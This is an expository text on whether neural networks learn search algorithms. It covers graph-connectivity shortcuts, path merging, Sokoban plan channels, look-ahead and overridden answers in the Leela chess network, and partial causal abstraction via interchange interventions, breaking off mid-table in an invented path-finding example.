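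A path of five vertices has the opposite problem. Its ends are connected but four edges apart, which is too far for a one-layer network with a capacity of 3.

| Pair of vertices | Connected? | Entry of M³ | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same triangle | yes | 9 | 9 |
| Different triangles | no | 0 | 9 |
| Ends of a five-vertex path | yes | 0 | 4 |

No cutoff on the product of degrees classifies all three pairs correctly, because the unconnected pair has a higher product than the ends of the path. M³ classifies the pairs in the triangles correctly but misses the connection between the ends of the path.

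Even a little degree counting can make the network link vertices that aren't connected. If A is the identity matrix and B is zero, the one-layer network's output on the triangles is 19/6 for two different vertices of the same triangle and 0 for vertices of different triangles. Adding bJ to the block that compares M with M raises every output by 6b. If every positive output counts as a connection, any positive b makes the network link the two triangles. With a higher cutoff, the network would still separate them when b is small.

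### Why long paths reward counting degrees

Whether B grows during training depends on which mistakes it corrects and which it causes. Let p_ij be the probability that the network assigns to i and j being connected, and let D_ij be the amount by which increasing B raises their score. Up to a constant factor, the loss then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{unconnected } i,j} D_{ij}\ -\ \sum_{\text{connected } i,j} \frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\Big]$$

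where the average runs over the training graphs. Training increases B when this quantity is negative.

The first sum is the penalty for linking unconnected vertices. The second is the reward for raising the scores of connected vertices, and it depends heavily on the probability the network already assigns to each connected pair. A pair with a probability of 0.99 contributes a factor of about 0.01, while a pair with a probability of 0.1 contributes a factor of 9.

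On the five-vertex path, the algorithmic part gives the two ends a score of zero, so the reward for raising their score is very large. There is no penalty, because every pair in the graph is connected. On the two triangles, the algorithmic part can recognise all the connected pairs by itself, and once it does, the reward almost disappears while the penalty for linking the triangles remains. A connected graph beyond the network's capacity therefore raises B, and a disconnected graph within its capacity eventually lowers B.

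The algorithmic part, by contrast, only raises the scores of connected pairs, so increasing A never makes the loss worse as long as B is zero. But it can't help with pairs beyond the network's capacity.

Training therefore has two phases. Early on, the network gives low probabilities even to close neighbours, so both parts grow. In a one-layer network trained on eight-vertex graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the easy pairs contribute little, and the balance between long connected graphs and short disconnected ones determines whether B keeps growing. In this experiment, the heuristic part's share of the weights first rose and then fell.

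The proofs about training cover only the simplified network, random graphs in which each edge appears independently of the others, and one loss function. They also assume non-negative weights that already have the form A⊗I + B⊗J when training starts. The experiments imposed neither condition on the weights, but the trained weights still came close to this form.

The proof that B ends at zero also relies on a more important assumption, that the penalty in the formula above outweighs the reward wherever training settles. Whether it does depends on the network's own probabilities as well as on the graphs, so the theorem doesn't give a percentage of long graphs at which the shortcut takes over. It explains which way each kind of graph pushes the weights.

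### Random graphs, chains and cliques

The theory was meant to explain why a transformer that succeeded on random graphs failed on other kinds. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs with 20 vertices, showing it each graph only once. On new random graphs of the same kind, it almost always classified every pair of vertices correctly. But it got almost none of the graphs completely right when they consisted of two separate ten-vertex chains, or of two separate ten-vertex cliques (groups in which every vertex is joined to every other).

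This measure is strict, because a graph with 20 vertices has 190 pairs and a single mistake counts as failure. A network that got each pair right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 0.3% of these graphs. The result shows that the network didn't learn an exact algorithm, but it may still have gotten most pairs right.

Long paths in the test graphs don't explain the failures either. The ends of a ten-vertex chain are nine edges apart, which is exactly the capacity of two layers, and all vertices in a clique are one edge apart. These are the errors expected from a shortcut. Yet the same kind of network was reliable on random graphs for distances up to nine edges, which suggests that it had also learned something like the algorithm. Knowing that an instance is short is therefore not enough to tell whether the network will solve it by search.

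The remedy is to remove graphs beyond the network's capacity from the training data. When Ye and colleagues trained the two-layer transformer only on graphs whose connected vertices were at most nine edges apart, it generalised to the two chains and did better on the cliques. In a simplified one-layer network, whose weights can be inspected directly, the same kind of restriction raised the algorithmic part to nearly 100% and kept the heuristic part from growing.

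Making the training graphs too easy also caused problems. A one-layer network has a capacity of 3. When it was trained only on graphs with paths of up to 2 edges, it solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones. When the limit was 4 edges, it did poorly on both. Training worked best with a limit of 3, which matches the network's capacity.

Capacity doesn't explain every failure, though. Ye and colleagues report that adding layers didn't fix the networks trained on unrestricted 20-vertex graphs. Paths in these graphs have at most 19 edges, and three layers of the simplified network can already handle 27. A deeper network would therefore see no graphs beyond its capacity and get no reward for counting degrees on such graphs. The networks may have failed partly because they needed examples near the limit, and random 20-vertex graphs have no paths close to 27 edges long.

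A network can rely on counting degrees to a small extent and still solve the two-chain test. Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of graphs beyond capacity and measured how much of the weights' *energy* (the sum of their squares) belonged to the algorithmic part. Simplified networks solved the test perfectly when this share exceeded roughly 90%.

The 90% figure is a share of the energy, not of the decision. J has nonzero entries everywhere, while I has them only on the diagonal, so even a small b can account for much of the energy. For a single block aI + bJ with eight vertices, a 90% energy share for the first term means that b is about a thirteenth of a. The experiment also varied the training data instead of removing B from a trained network, so it shows that the energy share and the test results are correlated, but it does not isolate the effect of B.

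### Merging paths in larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* examines a harder task, in which the graph has one-way edges and no cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network has to name the next vertex on a path between them. The paper tests the hypothesis described earlier, that the network merges sets of reachable vertices from layer to layer.

The researchers measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps a network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Graphs with randomly drawn edges usually have a lookahead of only 1 or 2. A six-layer transformer trained on them was inaccurate on longer lookaheads, even lookaheads of 5, which it had occasionally seen. Another transformer, trained on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless and to include all lookaheads up to 20 equally often, solved nearly all test graphs. A network can therefore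 fail on long instances because its training data contained too few of them, as well as because the instances are too long.

The researchers reconstructed the successful network's computation separately for each input. They first set each attention weight to zero or to a large value, and marked it as important if this lowered the score of the network's answer or disturbed a later important attention step. They then replaced vertex names in the input with unused ones and blanked out positions. If such a change altered an important attention weight, the changed name or position had to be encoded in one of the two embeddings involved. They linked these steps from the first layer to the last to produce a graph of the computation.

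The researchers counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken chain of merging steps carried that vertex's information to the final output. They checked 2,000 inputs, 100 at each lookahead, and report that path merging explains almost all examples for the trained networks. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network, a control that some alignment methods fail.

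However, this is a different kind of evidence from a high IIA. The procedure discards attention steps that are neither merges nor copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, so it can show that path merging is present but can't rule out other contributions. An input can also count as explained without passing a swap test. A stricter test would copy one vertex's reachable set from another graph and check whether the answer changes as path merging predicts. The paper cautions that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time on some examples.

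The learned algorithm was also less efficient than it could have been, because many merges didn't use the largest sets available at that layer. The network had more layers than its training graphs required, so training didn't require it to merge as fast as possible. This explains why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer, although the theoretical limit for its depth was much higher.

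Larger graphs were harder to learn, and depth doesn't explain why. With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, the share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, larger networks improved faster at first, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to solve the task. So an algorithm can be within a network's capacity but too hard for ordinary training to find. These were small transformers trained from scratch, and the paper leaves open whether much larger ones, or a training schedule that starts with easy graphs, would do better.

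### A plan that needs strengthening

The same question arises in a network that chooses between routes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network applies its three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal activations from one move to the next.

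The activations form grids, called channels, with the same layout as the board. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. A "down" channel and a "right" channel can together represent a route that goes down twice and then right twice.

The network builds such routes from both ends. It first activates squares next to boxes and targets. Small sets of weights, called kernels, then extend each route about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that make a route turn are weaker, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels, and the same kernels carry these back along the route. This removes dead ends and lets another route emerge.

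Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels by erasing what each had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels that represent routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, they also erased 37 of its channels chosen at random, which still cut the share by 41.3%. In a separate experiment, editing the channels for box and player movements made the player take a different move in 88.1% of cases.

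They also built a level with two equally good routes. The network initially represented both, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights that let the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. A rule that maps the board directly to a move would not need to represent both routes and have one suppress the other. This result is a kind of evidence for search that Othello-GPT's internal board could not provide, but it comes from a single specially made level.

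The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the strength of its extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilised longer routes. This may have worked because the signal otherwise fades with distance. If each square passed on 80% of its activation to the next, only about 1% would be left after 20 squares. With kernels 1.4 times as strong, each square would pass on 112%, so the signal would no longer fade. The real network is more complicated because it also has mechanisms that limit and suppress activations.

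In this case the network already had the algorithm for long routes, and strengthening it was enough. The result can be explained without a shortcut that takes over on large boards, but it doesn't rule one out, since it concerns only one level, and Taufeeque and colleagues think some of the other channels help choose moves by heuristics.

A search that runs out should therefore respond differently to experiments than one that a shortcut replaces. If a search runs out, more time or a stronger signal should extend it. In earlier work on the same type of Sokoban network, showing the network the first position ten times before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%. If a shortcut supplies the answer on long instances, strengthening the search doesn't remove the shortcut's errors. An experimenter would have to weaken the shortcut as well, or train the network on data that doesn't reward it.

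The errors also differ, at least in the simplified connectivity network. With only its algorithmic part, the network can miss a connection between distant vertices but never reports a false one. Degree counting can recover some of the missed connections, but it also links vertices that have no path between them. Researchers should count missed and false connections separately, because overall accuracy combines them.

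### What changes when the network writes down its steps

Language models can avoid some of the limits of depth by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied this with depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the target or a dead end, then backs up and tries another. The network writes the name of each vertex it visits, so it only has to work out one move at a time.

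Two layers are provably enough for a complete depth-first search. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the end of every edge also carries the edge's starting point. The second layer has two attention heads. One gives a high score c₁ to every vertex directly reachable from the current one, and subtracts c₁ if the written record shows that the search has already visited that vertex. The other gives a lower score c₂ to the vertex from which the search first reached the current one.

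Suppose the search reached a from s, and a leads to b and c. If the search has already explored b, the scores are about 0 for b, c₁ for c and c₂ for s, so the network moves to c. If c is also a dead end, the search returns to a. Both b and c now score about 0, so the network goes back to s. The path can be much longer than two edges, because the written record keeps track of the search.

A single layer can also do this in principle, but it must be much larger. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's size by multiplying its number of attention heads, its width and its numerical precision. On dense graphs with N vertices, the size of a single layer must grow at least as fast as N², whereas their two-layer network needs a size of only about N log N.

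Additional layers let the network look ahead before it moves. Ma and Sojoudi construct a network with k layers, for any k of at least 3, that checks whether an unvisited neighbour leads to the target within a fixed number of steps. Counting the move to that neighbour, the look-ahead extends to

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

edges, or 2 edges with three layers, 5 with five and 33 with eight. If the target is further away, the network continues with ordinary depth-first search. It may take a long detour, but it still finds a path if one exists. This is a different response to a long instance from both failing and guessing, since one search procedure gives way to a slower one. The look-ahead doesn't guarantee the shortest path, and Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that it makes the search exponentially faster in the worst case.

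These constructions show what a transformer could do rather than what training produces. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer network can learn depth-first search and apply it to graphs it has never seen, but their proof covers only narrow conditions. They fix the first layer by hand and train only part of the second, starting from specially chosen weights. The training examples are all renumbered copies of one graph and one search through it. Their experiments with 16-vertex graphs closely matched the predicted rates of learning.

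Training under more ordinary conditions has been less successful. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also tested networks that receive a written record of a depth-first search and must predict its next step. Three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation for each one, so they had no advantage in total computation. With the steps written out, longer paths don't require a deeper network, but at each step the network must still find the right edge in the graph and check it against everything the search has visited.

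## Can a network find the answer by look-ahead and then not use it?

Running out of layers explains a network's failures on long instances, but a network can also fail on a short instance after finding the answer. The best evidence for this comes from chess. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that explores what follows from them. Researchers studying look-ahead inside the network leave out the search program and keep only the *policy network*, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. Any look-ahead must then happen within its 15 layers. A bot that used only a Leela policy network still reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

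### Traces of a future move

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about a future move would sit on the squares involved in it. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, although nothing happens on h4 until the third move. (They count each player's turn as a separate move.)

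To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the best move was no longer good. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position. This is an interchange intervention, but as in the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues, there is no high-level model to predict the new output. They therefore measured only how far the *log odds* of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), fell.

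At layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most damaging unrelated square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, so the information seems to travel from the third move's square to the first move's.

One attention head, L12H12, carries out part of the look-ahead. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which set how strongly each square draws on every square, including itself. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single weight through which the first move's square draws on the third's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

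Other heads follow the way pieces move. For example, a "knight head" links squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that lands there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network uses such heads to work out what the piece could do next.

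A probe trained on the activations on the first move's square and on all the others also predicted the third move's square correctly in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The patching results suggest that the network also uses this information, since patching the activations on the third move's square changes its output.

These results come from selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line. They removed puzzles in which a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's moves more than 10% probability, since shortcut rules might be enough to solve them. They also removed puzzles in which the full network gave any of the player's moves less than 50%, because the researchers would not have known which line to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

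The 92% is therefore the probe's accuracy on hard puzzles that the network solves, not the share of positions in which it looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim look-ahead in every position. Their selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were generally weaker in the other selected puzzles. Because the researchers tested only puzzles that the network answers correctly, they could not have found one in which it finds the answer by look-ahead but plays another move.

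### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to lines of up to seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. Probes found the fifth move less reliably than the third, and the seventh only poorly, though still better than in a random network.

L12H12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move. It responds when the opponent captures the piece the player just moved and the player then moves to a different square. The pattern seems to work the same way at moves 1 to 3 as at moves 3 to 5, and this repetition at different depths is some evidence of search.

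But the importance of each part of the network depends strongly on the position. Head L12H12 is most important in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active in lines that don't. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. A collection of learned patterns for common tactics could produce this kind of specialisation too. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

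Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each position, so they call it look-ahead rather than search. Cruz therefore also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, where the network gave each move about half the probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, so the network seems to hold information about both lines at once.

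This is weaker evidence of a comparison than it may seem, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that lowers one must raise the other, even if the network scores each line separately. Picking the higher of two separate scores would still be a selection among candidates, but a very small one. A full tree search would also consider different replies by the opponent. Neither study found that the squares of the opponent's moves had a strong effect of their own, and Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles with an obvious reply. The experiments are evidence that the network looks ahead along one or two lines, but they do not show whether it searches a tree.

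### Forgotten puzzles

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong. To find out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped at an earlier layer, they ran the network as usual up to that layer and set the output of every later attention and feed-forward step to zero. They kept the later steps that rescale the activations, then passed the result through the network's own output stage.

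This method extends the *logit lens* and requires no training. Some other read-outs are trained to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide disagreement between that output and the earlier layers.

The researchers checked the read-outs by having them play chess against each other. Their Elo ratings rose from 351 for the input alone to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.) The intermediate read-outs are therefore meaningful, but they play much worse than the complete network.

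A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the right first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, but the complete network retreats the queen to c8.

| Read-out | Queen takes on f1 (right) | Queen to c8 (played) |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| After layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
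| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues selected hard puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, but report stricter cutoffs. They also required the complete network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could at least follow the winning line. Forgetting was not rare, since this selection left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and a similar selection of puzzles that the network solves produced 23,601.

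The network also doesn't forget these answers because the winning lines are too long for it. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which Jenner and colleagues count as only three moves.

The definition is broad, however, because a move counts as forgotten even if it ranked first at only one early layer. In the example, the queen capture already has 46% after layer 0, probably because the early layers tend to rank captures highly. Two other figures are more informative. The right move still ranked first after layer 13 in 3,781 of the puzzles (44%). It ranked first just before the network's last feed-forward step in 63.4%, which suggests that much of the change happens in that step.

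### Was the look-ahead still working?

An intermediate layer can rank the right move first simply by favouring captures and checks. In the forgotten puzzles, 77.9% of the right moves are captures and 76.9% are checks, so favouring them would often give the right move without any look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles.

The results were similar to those on solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Look-ahead was counted as present if this patch did more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares, which was the case in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that could be tested this way. In the example with the queen, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 reduced the right move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so some of the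 little probability the move still had depended on this connection.

Probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten ones. But the probe needs the first move's square as a starting point, and for forgotten puzzles the researchers had to supply the correct square because the network's own output would have pointed to the wrong move. The probe therefore shows that the network holds information about how the winning line continues after its first move.

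These results show that look-ahead was present, but the right move could still have ranked first at the intermediate layers for some other reason. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13. When they zeroed the one weight in L12H12, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the other 4,095 weights in that head. Zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

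The researchers call these figures lower bounds, since the information could also reach the first move's square by other routes. But for more than half of these puzzles, the experiments don't show that the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead. So there is good evidence that the network sometimes finds the right move by looking ahead and then plays a different one, but how often this happens is uncertain. The count of 8,648 is too high unless look-ahead produced the intermediate answer in every forgotten puzzle.

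The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, its estimate is higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. The two outputs can differ in this way because the value head receives the position after the move, which makes its task easier. Its average estimate is 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the right move.

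### A learned preference for safety

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which would be wrong in these positions though sensible in most.

To measure it, they used scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety and threats. If a move m changes the score for a concept c by Δc_m, and the read-out at layer ℓ gives the move the probability π_ℓ(m), then the layer's preference for the concept is

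$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

If a layer gives 80% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that lowers it by 30, its preference for king safety is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2. Early and middle layers gave more weight to threats against the opponent and attacks on the opposing king, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own side.

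To test for causation, the researchers next computed the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase the complete network's preference for a concept, averaged over ordinary positions. They then pushed the activations along that direction or against it, a technique called steering. The best setting, at layer 13, made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, even though the researchers had chosen it on a different set.

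On that other set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same setting solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions worked much worse. Steering therefore shows that the final choice depends on something related to safety.

Steering may do more than uncover answers the network had already found, since the same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Winning moves in puzzles tend to be aggressive, so pushing the network towards aggression will produce some right answers whether or not it had computed them. Zeroing the look-ahead weights in the steered network would help separate the two effects, because answers that came from look-ahead should then disappear more often than the others.

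The Stockfish formulas are also only proxies for whatever the network represents. They score the position after a single move. Steering with several other concepts also beat steering with random directions. Sandmann and colleagues did not find the circuit that carries out the override, so "safety" is a better description of the pattern in the replaced moves than of a mechanism.

Training would have taught the network the right move in nearly all of the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up. Leela's policy network learns to match how often Monte Carlo tree search visits each move. These visit counts need not agree with a puzzle's solution, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran the same search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received the most visits in 99.4% of them, and 93.1% of all visits on average. The positions most likely never occurred in training, so a tendency that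 works in ordinary games may have carried over to them.

Removing the last layer would not be a good remedy, because it raises the network's rating by about 600 points, so its contribution is valuable in most positions. In the complete engine, tree search can correct the error. The search initially does little to explore moves to which the network gives a low probability, but it still finds the right move if it runs long enough.

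### When a correct description predicts the wrong move

Suppose a high-level model has one variable, the best line found by look-ahead, and outputs the first move of that line. For the puzzle in the table, this model predicts the queen capture, but the network retreats the queen. The model may correctly describe what L12H12 and related components do and still predict the wrong move.

This also affects interchange interventions, although Sandmann and colleagues did not compute an IIA. If an experimenter copied a winning line from another position into the network, the late layers could override that line too. IIA compares only final outputs, so the swap would count as a failure even if the experimenter had located the variable correctly. A low IIA on such inputs could mean that the network doesn't look ahead, or that it looks ahead and then overrides the result.

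Researchers can help distinguish these cases by reading out the network's answer before the override, as Sandmann and colleagues did after layer 13. A high-level model could also include a second variable for safety and a rule for when it overrides the look-ahead answer. This would treat the override as a way of mixing algorithms, distinct from switching between them or adding their results. But unless researchers had identified the circuit, they would have to guess the rule from the network's moves.

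Behaviour alone would mislead in the opposite way. Someone who saw the network miss a mate in two might conclude that it can't look three moves ahead, although it may have done so in that position.

It is unclear whether overrides are common outside chess. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran the causal experiments on only one. They cite earlier reports that late layers of language models replace correct intermediate answers when the prompt contains false examples. Those models had no tree search to correct the final answer.

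## What does it mean for the search description to hold on only some inputs?

The chess network looks ahead in some positions, and the graph networks searched reliably only up to a certain path length. We can still use the search algorithm as the high-level model of such networks if we limit the claim to the inputs where it holds. A *partial abstraction* is the claim that a high-level model describes the network's computation on a stated subset of inputs. It leaves open what the network does on other inputs, which might be a shortcut or a different algorithm.

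The formal theory allows such restrictions, since *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* shows that interchange abstraction is exactly the strict condition restricted to states that some or all actual inputs produce. Choosing the subset is difficult because almost any hypothesis holds on at least one or two inputs. A partial abstraction therefore needs a large subset, or one that follows a rule people can apply to new inputs.

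### The largest group in which every swap works

The idea goes back to *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which studied how negation reverses entailment. For example, "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". A simple algorithm for this task works out which of two words entails the other, stores the result in a variable, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". The paper examines whether BERT, fine-tuned on such sentences, stores and uses the same variable.

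They used a random sample of swaps to choose the most promising of 36 locations in the network. There they ran a swap for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps. They then drew a graph whose vertices are whole inputs, with an edge between two inputs if swaps between them give the output that the algorithm predicts. For a path-finding network, whose inputs are themselves graphs, each vertex would represent a whole input graph. If every input in a group has an edge to every other, the group is a clique, and the algorithm correctly predicts the output of every swap within it.

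The largest cliques they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. Even the largest covers less than 4% of the examples, but it involves only 13 of the 69 more specific words (such as "dance" in the pair above) in the dataset, so it isn't a random selection. Geiger and colleagues also calculated that if each edge existed with a probability of one half, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸. They caution that BERT may follow the algorithm on larger subsets too, because it could store the variable in different places for different inputs and their search for cliques was not exhaustive.

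In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the same test to harder sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread". They sampled 1,000 examples and used only those that the network answered correctly. For the hypothesis that BERT computes how the objects of the two sentences relate, the largest clique had 383 members. For an older type of network, which did much worse on the task, it had only 7. Every variation of the hypothesis they tried gave a smaller clique, but one that also included a subject noun still reached 372. The size of the largest clique can therefore separate a good hypothesis from a very poor one, but it is less useful for choosing between similar hypotheses.

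The test is also very sensitive to single failures. If one swap between two inputs fails, those inputs can't belong to the same clique, even if each works with every other input. Suppose a hypothesis is nearly right everywhere, but each pair independently has a 1% chance of failing. A group of 20 inputs contains 190 pairs, and about one in seven groups of that size has no failures. A group of 50 contains 1,225 pairs, and only about one in 220,000 has none. The largest clique can therefore be much smaller than the set of inputs that the hypothesis describes well. Geiger and colleagues did not expect perfect agreement, because training is approximate and even their best network made mistakes.

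### Allowing a few failures

The method that Li and colleagues developed tolerates some failures. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Draw an edge between two inputs if the swaps succeed in both directions, and look for large groups that contain at least 98% of all possible edges. This share is the group's *density*.
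4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest dense group exactly would take too long, so the program builds groups step by step. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most edges and keeps adding whichever input leaves the density highest, as long as the density stays at 0.98 or above. It saves the largest group, removes it from the graph and repeats the search. The inputs left at the end form a final group that the hypothesis describes poorly.

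A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so a density of 0.98 allows 99 pairs to fail. The failures could be scattered, or they could all involve one input that fails with every other member. The density therefore describes the group as a whole and guarantees nothing about any one member.

The groups account for the score of 0.78 in the logic task. Suppose the location meant to hold the answer to "(A and B) or C" holds only C. Swaps among inputs where "A and B" is false give the predicted result, because the answer equals C. Swaps among inputs where "A and B" is true also give the predicted result, because the answer is true whatever C is. Swaps between the two groups fail whenever C is false in the source input.

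This account also predicts the score fairly well. A, B and C are each true half the time, so "A and B" is true for a quarter of the inputs. Two random inputs fall into the same group with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and half of the swaps between groups succeed. That gives an IIA of about 0.81.

Li and colleagues then made "A and B" a separate variable and repeated the procedure at a location that matched it only partly. This time the groups differed in whether A was true. Starting from a hypothesis about only the answer, they had worked out the order of the network's computation, which is "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". Classifiers also predicted well which group a new input belonged to, using either the truth values of A, B and C or the network's internal features.

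The second experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant sentence and then retrieves the name from that position. Li and colleagues took 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and swapped its activations at the end of the question.

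Only 24% of the pairs had an edge. The group that fit the hypothesis was mostly questions about the first three sentences or the last one. Questions about the fourth to ninth sentences mostly fell outside it. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position, but the swaps revealed it without anyone first sorting the inputs by position.

A classifier that used only the position reached an IIA of 90% and a density of 81% on new inputs. A second classifier reached an IIA of 98% and a density of 97% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Density is lower than IIA because each edge requires a successful swap in both directions. If the two successes were independent, an IIA of 90% would give a density of 81%.

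These scores should be read together with the share of inputs each classifier accepts, because a classifier can raise its score by accepting fewer inputs.

There are other ways to deal with swaps that fail between groups besides restricting the inputs. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) discuss the general condition that two low-level values can share a high-level label only if they have the same effects. Swaps that fail between groups violate this condition. Total cholesterol also violates it, because it adds together one type that raises the rate of heart disease and one that lowers it. In the logic task, the label "answer is true" covers some inputs with C true and others with C false, and copying C from the first kind has a different effect than copying it from the second.

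Partial abstraction removes the conflict by separating these inputs. Xia and Bareinboim keep all the inputs and treat the high-level value as a probability distribution over the low-level values it could stand for. If a network searches only on short instances, their method would probably produce a model with uncertain predictions, whereas separating the inputs could show which ones the search works on.

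### An invented example with short and long paths

Li and colleagues did not apply their method to search. The following invented example shows how it could work for a path-finding network.

The network has to output the first vertex on the shortest route from s to t. It searches up to three edges from s. If it reaches t, it stores the first vertex of the route and outputs it. Otherwise it stores nothing and outputs the neighbour of s with the most edges. The high-level model has one variable, the first vertex on the shortest route, and outputs its value.

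Instances 1, 2 and 3 have routes of two or three edges, and their answers are a, b and c. Instances 4, 5 and 6 have routes of seven or more edges, and their answers are d, d and e. In all six instances, the right answer also happens to be the neighbour with the most edges, so the network answers them all correctly.

After a swap, the high-level model predicts that the network will give the source's answer. The network does so when the source is short, because it reads the answer from the copied vertex. If the source is long, the copied value is empty, so the network counts edges in the base graph and gives the base's answer.

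| Base | Source 1 (a) | Source 2 (b) | Source 3 (c) | Source 4 (d) | Source 5 (d) | Source 6 (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, short | – | works | works | fails | fails | fails |
| 2, short | works | – | works | fails | fails | fails |
| 3, short | works | works | – | fails | fails | fails |
| 4, long | works | works | works | – | works | fails |
| 5, long | works | works | works | works | – | fails |
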